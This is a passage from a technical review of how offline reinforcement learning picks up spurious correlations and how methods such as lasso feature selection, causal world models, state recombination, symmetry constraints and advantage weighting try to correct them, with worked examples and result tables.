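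This need not conflict with the finding that distance from the best policy harms offline learning, because the two studies tested different things. Santos and colleagues trained value functions offline and tested them in the same environment. The study of generated layouts used imitation of recorded behaviour to prepare or assist a program that also learned by acting, so the program could correct some of the poorer behaviour it had copied.

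The evidence on dataset size is more consistent. In the mazes that Ghugare and colleagues used, training on ten times as many transitions barely improved performance on new combinations of starts and goals. In Enduro, adding more records of the same kind helped, but choosing better among the existing records helped more. Size and variety are hard to separate because a larger log usually contains more rare events. In the maze task of Gupta and colleagues, 200 episodes with random goals made up 3% of the log but contained nearly all the evidence that the goal could be somewhere other than the top-right corner.

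## Correcting the problem by restricting what the learner can use

An analyst who cannot change the log can still limit what the learner uses from it. In the lawn example, deleting the pool feature leaves one weight for watering, and least squares sets it to the correct value of 1 even if the two features match in every record. But deleting the grass feature instead also leaves one weight that fits such a log perfectly, and the program would water soaked grass whenever the pool was crowded. A restriction helps only if the analyst knows, or can find out, which features to exclude.

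### Selecting features by their relevance to reward

Zhou (2024), in *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a linear estimation method that keeps only the state components relevant to reward. The method assumes that the state has two parts. The first, u, determines the reward, and its next value depends only on u and the action. The second, v, can depend on anything but never influences u or the reward.

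Under this assumption, the best action values depend only on u and the action. We can see this by running fitted Q-iteration from zero. The first round's targets are the rewards, which depend only on u and the action. Each later target adds the estimated value of the next u, which also depends only on the current u and the action.

The analyst needs to know that such a division exists, but not which components belong to u. Zhou's method finds them with a thresholded *lasso*, which in its general form has three steps:

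1. Fit the weights with a penalty on their absolute sizes, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Unlike the ridge penalty, this can set weights to exactly zero.
2. Drop every feature whose weight is below a threshold.
3. Fit the remaining features again by least squares, without the penalty.

Here is what these steps do in the lawn example with k = 2, 1% disagreement and a threshold of 0.2:

| Penalty λ | Weight on grass | Weight on pool | Features kept | Refitted estimate, dry and empty |
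|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 | grass | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.15 | grass | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.30 | both | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.47 | pool | −0.98 |

With a strong penalty, the lasso removes the causal feature and makes the estimate worse than an ordinary fit. Rescaling the pool feature to the same size as the grass feature prevents this. The lasso then gives the pool a weight of zero at any penalty and keeps the grass as long as λ is below 2. Four cameras that each report z at its original size would not change the result, because splitting a weight among copies doesn't reduce the sum of absolute weights.

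If the features always occur together, the log alone is not enough to select the right one. With k = 2, the lasso keeps the pool and drops the grass, because the pool produces the same output with half the weight. With k = 1, every split of the weight between them has the same loss and the same penalty, so the choice is arbitrary.

Selection can also remove a feature that matters only later. A courier's fuel level may not affect the pay for today's trip but may determine whether tomorrow's trip is possible. A screen based on immediate reward would drop fuel level. Zhou's assumption rules out this case, because fuel would influence u without being part of it, so the analyst has to check that no component outside u influences it.

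da Costa Cunha and colleagues test the case in which someone supplies the right features. Their method, CausalPPO, ignores the spurious features by construction. On three versions of the cart-pole task with different physics, they report a "gap reduction" of 99.8–100%. A policy that never receives a feature cannot respond to it, so the result mainly confirms that the exclusion works. It does not show how to find the features to exclude. The underlying algorithm, PPO, also learns by acting, so this is not a test on fixed data.

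### World models with fewer inputs

A learner can select separate inputs for each thing it predicts, instead of one set of features for the whole task. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a program can then train on transitions that the model generates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car whose speed depends on the accelerator and brake but not on the windscreen wiper. A model trained on rainy days may predict that the car will slow down whenever the wiper is on, and this prediction fails in other weather.

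They analyse the linear case. Suppose a quantity y equals b times a causal input x, apart from noise, and a spurious input z equals gx throughout the log. For any number h, the prediction

ŷ = (b − hg)x + hz

fits the log equally well. Outside the log, it differs from the correct prediction by h(z − gx). If no input is ever larger than M in absolute value, and the noise is never larger than ε, the prediction error is therefore at most

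M |h| (|g| + 1) + ε

In the original lawn example with k = 2, the second feature is twice the first, so g = 2, and gradient descent gives it a weight of h = 0.4. For dry grass and an empty pool, the formula gives an error of 0.4 × |−2 − 2| = 1.6, which is the difference between the estimate of −0.6 and the true value of 1. The bound is 2 × 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

A second theorem extends this to the value of a policy. If V̂ is its value in the learned model and V its true value, then

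|V̂ − V| ≤ 2√2 R √δ / (1 − γ)² + γRS / (2(1 − γ)²) × [ nε + (1 + g_max) h_max N ]

R is the largest possible reward, S is the largest possible state component, n is the number of state components, and δ limits how far the policy departs from the behaviour policy. N is the total number of spurious inputs across all n predictions. Each spurious input adds the same amount to the bound. When N = 0, the strength of the correlations no longer affects the bound, but the first term remains. The bound can far exceed the actual error, since 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. It therefore supports removing spurious inputs but doesn't predict how much this would improve a policy.

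These theorems assume that the true causal structure is known. In practice, Zhu and colleagues learn it from the log with a method called FOCUS:

1. For each current variable and each next-step variable, test whether the two are *conditionally independent*. This means that once the other current variables are known, the current variable gives no further information about the next-step one.
2. Keep the link between them if the test's p-value is below a threshold.
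3. Build a world model in which each prediction receives only its linked inputs.
4. Train a policy with this model using MOPO, an existing offline method that reduces the rewards of generated transitions where the model is uncertain.

If the log records rain, the test must hold it fixed, or the wiper will seem to slow the car. But the test must not hold fixed a common effect of the variables it compares, because that can make unrelated variables look related. For example, a car may fail to start because the tank is empty or the battery is dead. Among cars that failed to start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a dead battery, although the two faults are unrelated in general. Since the future cannot cause the past, Zhu and colleagues condition on the other current variables and leave out the other next-step variables.

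One test of FOCUS used a toy car that must reach a destination. The state has six numbers (direction, speed, two velocity components and two position coordinates) and the action is a steering angle, so there are 42 possible links between these seven inputs and the six numbers in the next state. When the behaviour policy keeps the speed constant, the sideways velocity v_x and the forward velocity v_y satisfy v_x² + v_y² = v². The model can then use v_x to help predict forward movement, although only v_y causes it. With a million samples, the full method classified 99.3% of links correctly. An earlier method built for online learning reached 52%, which is close to guessing. FOCUS's accuracy fell to 62% with a linear independence test, and to 65% when the test also conditioned on next-step variables.

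For policy learning, they compared FOCUS with ordinary MOPO on three kinds of log:

| Task and log | FOCUS | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Car, random policies | 68.1 | −30.3 |
| Car, one partly trained policy | −58.9 | −50.1 |
| Car, all records from that policy's training | 86.2 | 46.2 |
| Pendulum, random policies | 23.5 | 8.5 |
| Pendulum, one partly trained policy | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| Pendulum, all records from that policy's training | 49.2 | 43.4 |

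The logs from a single policy are the least varied. With such a log, FOCUS, MOPO and the earlier method all failed on the car task. On the pendulum, FOCUS still learned something, but MOPO did not. The smallest relative gain for FOCUS there came from the most varied log, which fits the theory because varied data weakens the spurious correlations. The returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 18 to 41 for FOCUS on the car task, and the comparison covers only two small tasks.

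The lawn example shows why a narrow log can make the test fail. If the pool and the grass always agree, neither adds information about the reward once the other is known, so even a perfect test would give no reason to keep either link. An unrecorded common cause has the opposite effect, making the test keep a link it should drop. If the log omits the rain, the test cannot hold it fixed, so it keeps the wiper as an input.

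Even a correct world model may leave the value function wrong. Suppose someone corrects the lawn program's model so that the reward depends only on the grass. If the program still generates records only from logged states, the pool and the grass agree in all of them, and gradient descent again gives the value function weights of (0.2, 0.4). The model has to supply rewards for states where the two features disagree.

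### Varying parts of the state that share a hidden cause

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, create such states deliberately. Their example is a self-driving car that usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic don't affect each other, but unrecorded factors such as human activity influence both. If a special event fills the roads at night, a policy that relies on the usual combination may drive badly. Unlike in the hospital example, the hidden cause influences two parts of the state and has no direct effect on the reward.

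They write the hidden cause as c and let each component of the next state depend on the current state, the action and c. The aim is a policy that performs well even if the distribution of c changes:

choose π to maximise the lowest expected return over all distributions of c within a distance σ of the usual one

Earlier work on robustness usually allows for any small change in the transition probabilities. These small changes may not include heavy traffic at night, which is a large change in one particular direction. Allowing for changes that large in every direction also admits many that could never happen, which makes the policy overcautious. Ding and colleagues prove that for some tasks with T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, their kind of robust policy earns at least T/8 more in the worst case than the usual kind, however large the changes the usual kind allows for. The theorem applies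 to large shifts in a hidden cause with two possible values, and proves only that such tasks exist.

Since nobody observes c, the practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, approximates the effect of changing it:

1. Pick a fraction of the records in a training batch, and pick one state component at random in each.
2. Replace that component with its value from another record, chosen to differ as much as possible in this component and as little as possible in the others.
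3. Predict the reward and next state from the altered state, using a model that learns which inputs affect which outputs and pays a penalty for every link.
4. Train the policy on the mixture of original and altered records with SAC, a standard algorithm that learns by acting.

The analyst does not have to name a spurious feature or know the hidden cause, but the model must correctly predict the results of the altered states. If the second step exchanged pool readings in the original lawn log, those predictions would depend on whether the model linked the result to the grass or to the pool, the same choice the analyst had to make when recombining those records by hand. A single link to either one fits the log equally well, so the penalty on links would be the same for both.

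Ding and colleagues built eight simulated tasks, four in driving and four in robot manipulation. In *distraction* tasks, an irrelevant part of the state is correlated with a relevant one. In *composition* tasks, both correlated parts matter, such as the positions of a door and its handle. The table gives rewards after the researchers changed the correlation. A score of 1 equals the reward SAC earned under the training conditions.

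| Task | Kind | SAC | Best of six other methods | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (driving) | distraction | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| CarType (driving) | distraction | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Behavior (driving) | composition | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing (driving) | composition | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Lift (manipulation) | distraction | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe (manipulation) | distraction | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
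| Stack (manipulation) | composition | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door (manipulation) | composition | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC averaged 0.91 and SAC averaged 0.40. Under the training conditions, RSC-SAC scored between 0.92 and 1.06, so the protection barely reduced its performance. Two of the comparison methods, one that recombines parts of records and one that samples uncertain transitions more often, scored no higher than 0.83 on any task after the change.

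Further tests measured how much individual steps contributed. On Behavior, removing the learned links reduced the score from 1.02 to 0.51, and removing the changes to the state reduced it to 0.66. A simpler alternative, SAC with a penalty on first-layer weights, became more robust on distraction tasks but not on composition tasks. This makes sense because dropping a feature doesn't help when the task needs both.

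Altering between 20% and 70% of the records worked well, altering 1% gave no protection, and altering more than 80% hurt performance even under the training conditions. Swapping values can also break a real relationship. If a robot is holding a cup, changing the cup's height but not the gripper's creates a situation that cannot occur. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested only states described by a fairly small set of numbers, not camera images.

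All these results come from programs that kept collecting new transitions as they learned. The four steps could in principle run on a fixed log, but an offline learner could not discover its model's mistakes by acting on its predictions. The experiments therefore support the method for online learning but do not show how well it works offline.

### Treating equivalent situations alike

Sometimes the analyst knows that a certain change to the state should not affect which action is best. For example, if a robot arm and its target rotate together, the same joint movements remain best. Such a change is a *symmetry* of the task, and the analyst can use it to restrict the learner without removing any feature.

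In the lawn example, changing the pool reading should leave the value of watering the same. A *consistency loss* builds this in by adding the squared difference between the outputs for a state and its changed version. With k = 2, this difference is 4w₂ in absolute value, so the loss on the original log becomes

(1 − w₁ − 2w₂)² + 16κw₂²

where κ sets the strength of the new term. For any positive κ, the only minimum is the correct pair of weights, (1, 0). The method needs no reward for the new state, but it does need the analyst to be right. If the analyst wrongly declared that the grass makes no difference, the only minimum would be (0, 0.5), and the fit to the log would be just as good.

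Weltevrede and colleagues study how symmetry interacts with pessimism. They train a simulated arm with its shoulder at one of four points spaced 90 degrees apart on a circle, then test it with the shoulder at other points. They prove that large reductions in the estimated values can be harmless if they preserve the symmetry, while smaller reductions that break it can cause wrong actions in new positions.

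The positive theorem applies to an infinitely wide network that learns from a given list of action values. It requires that equivalent states have equal values, that the training states are those the best policy visits, and that the training positions include every combination of the chosen rotations, as the four quarter turns do. The best action's listed value must also exceed the others by at least a certain margin.

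The margin depends on the network, the training states, the true values and the required probability of success. The researchers say it does not depend on the amount of pessimism, which would allow the pessimism to be arbitrarily large. But their proof assumes that the lowered values are no larger in absolute size than the true ones. This is false when the lowered values are far below zero, so the required margin might grow with the pessimism. The proof of the negative result relies on a similar step.

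That result uses a task with three actions. Action 1 ends the task with a reward of r, while actions 2 and 3 give no reward and leave the program where it is. The true values are r, γr and γr at every position on the circle. The listed values never exceed the true ones, but the reductions vary by position. The table shows the listed values for r = 1, γ = 0.9 and a maximum reduction of 1, along with the values at 45 degrees that continue the pattern.

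| Position | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, training | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 45°, new | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |
| 90°, training | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180°, training | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270°, training | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Moving from one training position to the next rotates the values of actions 2 and 3 a quarter turn around the point (0.4, 0.4). Continuing that rotation to 45 degrees puts action 3 at 0.4 + 0.71 = 1.11. Action 3 now looks better than action 1, so the program does nothing forever. The true value of action 3 is 0.9, so values that were too low in training have led to an estimate that is too high in a new position. A real network would follow the pattern only approximately, and the theorem requires a reduction large enough to outweigh the deviation.

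The tests with ordinary networks averaged 50 training runs, with returns of about 1 for the best possible performance:

| Largest reduction | Symmetric, new positions | Asymmetric, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Symmetric reductions of 10 gave much better results than asymmetric reductions of 0.1. The last asymmetric value overstates the difference in generalisation, because those networks already performed poorly in the training positions, with a return of 0.51. In the symmetric lists, the researchers subtracted the full amount from every action except the best one, so more pessimism made the best action stand out more clearly. An offline learner would lack this advantage, because pessimism lowers its estimates of actions with few records, which may include the best one.

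A log can easily make pessimism asymmetric, for instance if a different behaviour policy collected the data at each position. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tested ways of enforcing the symmetry with two full offline methods, CQL and *implicit Q-learning* (IQL). IQL trains a *critic* network to estimate values and a separate *actor* network to imitate the logged actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. Training the actor is the second stage, called *policy extraction*.

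Each log contained only ten runs from a single shoulder position. The "expert" log came from a well-trained policy, the "suboptimal" log came from the same policy with 60% random actions, and the "mixed" log combined five runs of each. The researchers then used quarter turns in two ways. They trained either on rotated copies of the records or on the original records with a consistency loss on the network's outputs. For IQL, the table shows results with these methods applied only to the actor.

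| Method and log | No rotations | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Training on rotated copies and using the rotations in a consistency loss both helped a great deal. With IQL, the consistency loss did much better than rotated copies on the two poorer logs, but with CQL it was clearly better only on the expert log. Weltevrede and colleagues expected the consistency loss to do better because it requires equal outputs in equivalent states, whether or not those outputs are accurate, and their theorems suggest that symmetry matters more than accuracy.

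The consistency loss is applied during policy extraction because only the actor chooses actions after training. Applying it to IQL's critic alone left the results at 0.52, 0.33 and 0.32, about the same as without rotations. The actor's training used the critic's values only for the original records, so correct values for rotated states had no effect on the actor. Applying the loss to both networks gave 0.98, 0.96 and 0.91, which is not clearly better than applying it to the actor alone. CQL has no separate actor in these experiments, so the loss is applied to its value function.

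The method requires a real symmetry that the analyst knows in advance. If one of the arm's positions were next to a wall, a movement that worked elsewhere could hit the wall, but the consistency loss would still train the policy to treat the positions alike. The researchers also chose the strength of the loss using simulator tests in other positions, which a strictly offline learner could not run. Their evidence covers one task and two algorithms.

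### Comparing each action with the average

A less direct restriction is on how strongly each record changes the policy. *Policy-gradient* methods train a policy network directly. After each recorded action, they change that action's probability in proportion to either its action value or its advantage, which is the action value minus the average value of the state. *Breaking Habits* argues that using the advantage, a common choice, can weaken policy confounding, the false connections that arise when a policy visits only some combinations of features.

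In the paper's main example, a program starts in a corridor and must fetch a key from one end, then open a door at the other. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without the key, and loses 0.01 per step. Since a competent program nearly always has the key when it reaches the door, a network can learn to ignore the key and rely on location alone.

Suppose the average value V depends only on location, while the action value Q still depends on the full state. Let P be the probability of a particular combination of key and action at the current location, and let Q_other be the average value of the other combinations there. Then V = PQ + (1 − P)Q_other, and so

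A = Q − V = (1 − P)(Q − Q_other)

The factor 1 − P shrinks the advantage of common combinations. At the door, this gives the following values for the move right, which opens the door if the program has the key:

| Chance that the policy picks the best action | Share of visits with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
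| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The action values of these two moves are always 1 and 0. If the program used them directly, every success would strengthen the move to the right, and a failure without the key would change nothing. Using advantages reverses this emphasis. The average update over unlimited data is the same either way, so advantages help only because real training uses limited batches, which may contain no visits without the key.

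Experiments in three small grid tasks agree with this account. PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, performed well on altered versions of the tasks when they used advantages and poorly when they used action values. Rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size removed the benefit for PPO. The paper suggests that this is why PPO formed bad habits in the earlier icy-maze experiments, since most versions of PPO rescale advantages by default. Larger batches helped with action values in two of the tasks but made little difference in the icy maze.

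All these programs trained on new data from their current policy, and there are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to fixed data. A program that always picks the action with the highest value gains nothing from using advantages, because subtracting the same number from every action's value doesn't change their order. The formula also requires action values that distinguish states with the key from states without it. Recorded returns distinguish them, but an offline learner usually fits its action values with a network, which may also ignore the key. According to the paper, the theorem no longer holds in its current form if a network supplies the action values.

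Offline methods that do use advantages may use them differently from policy-gradient training, where a large negative advantage pushes the policy away from a mistake. IQL's actor gives each logged action a weight of exp(τA), where τ is a positive setting. With τ = 3, the first row of the table, and an average value that ignores the key, moving right with the key gets a weight of 2.50. Without the key, the wrong move right gets 0.12 and the correct move left, whose advantage is −0.657, gets 0.14. A large negative advantage therefore makes the actor almost ignore a record, even one of the correct action in the rare state.

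The argument could still apply to a log of complete runs if a learner used the recorded returns in policy-gradient updates. But the log would have to include visits to the door without the key, which are very rare under a good behaviour policy.
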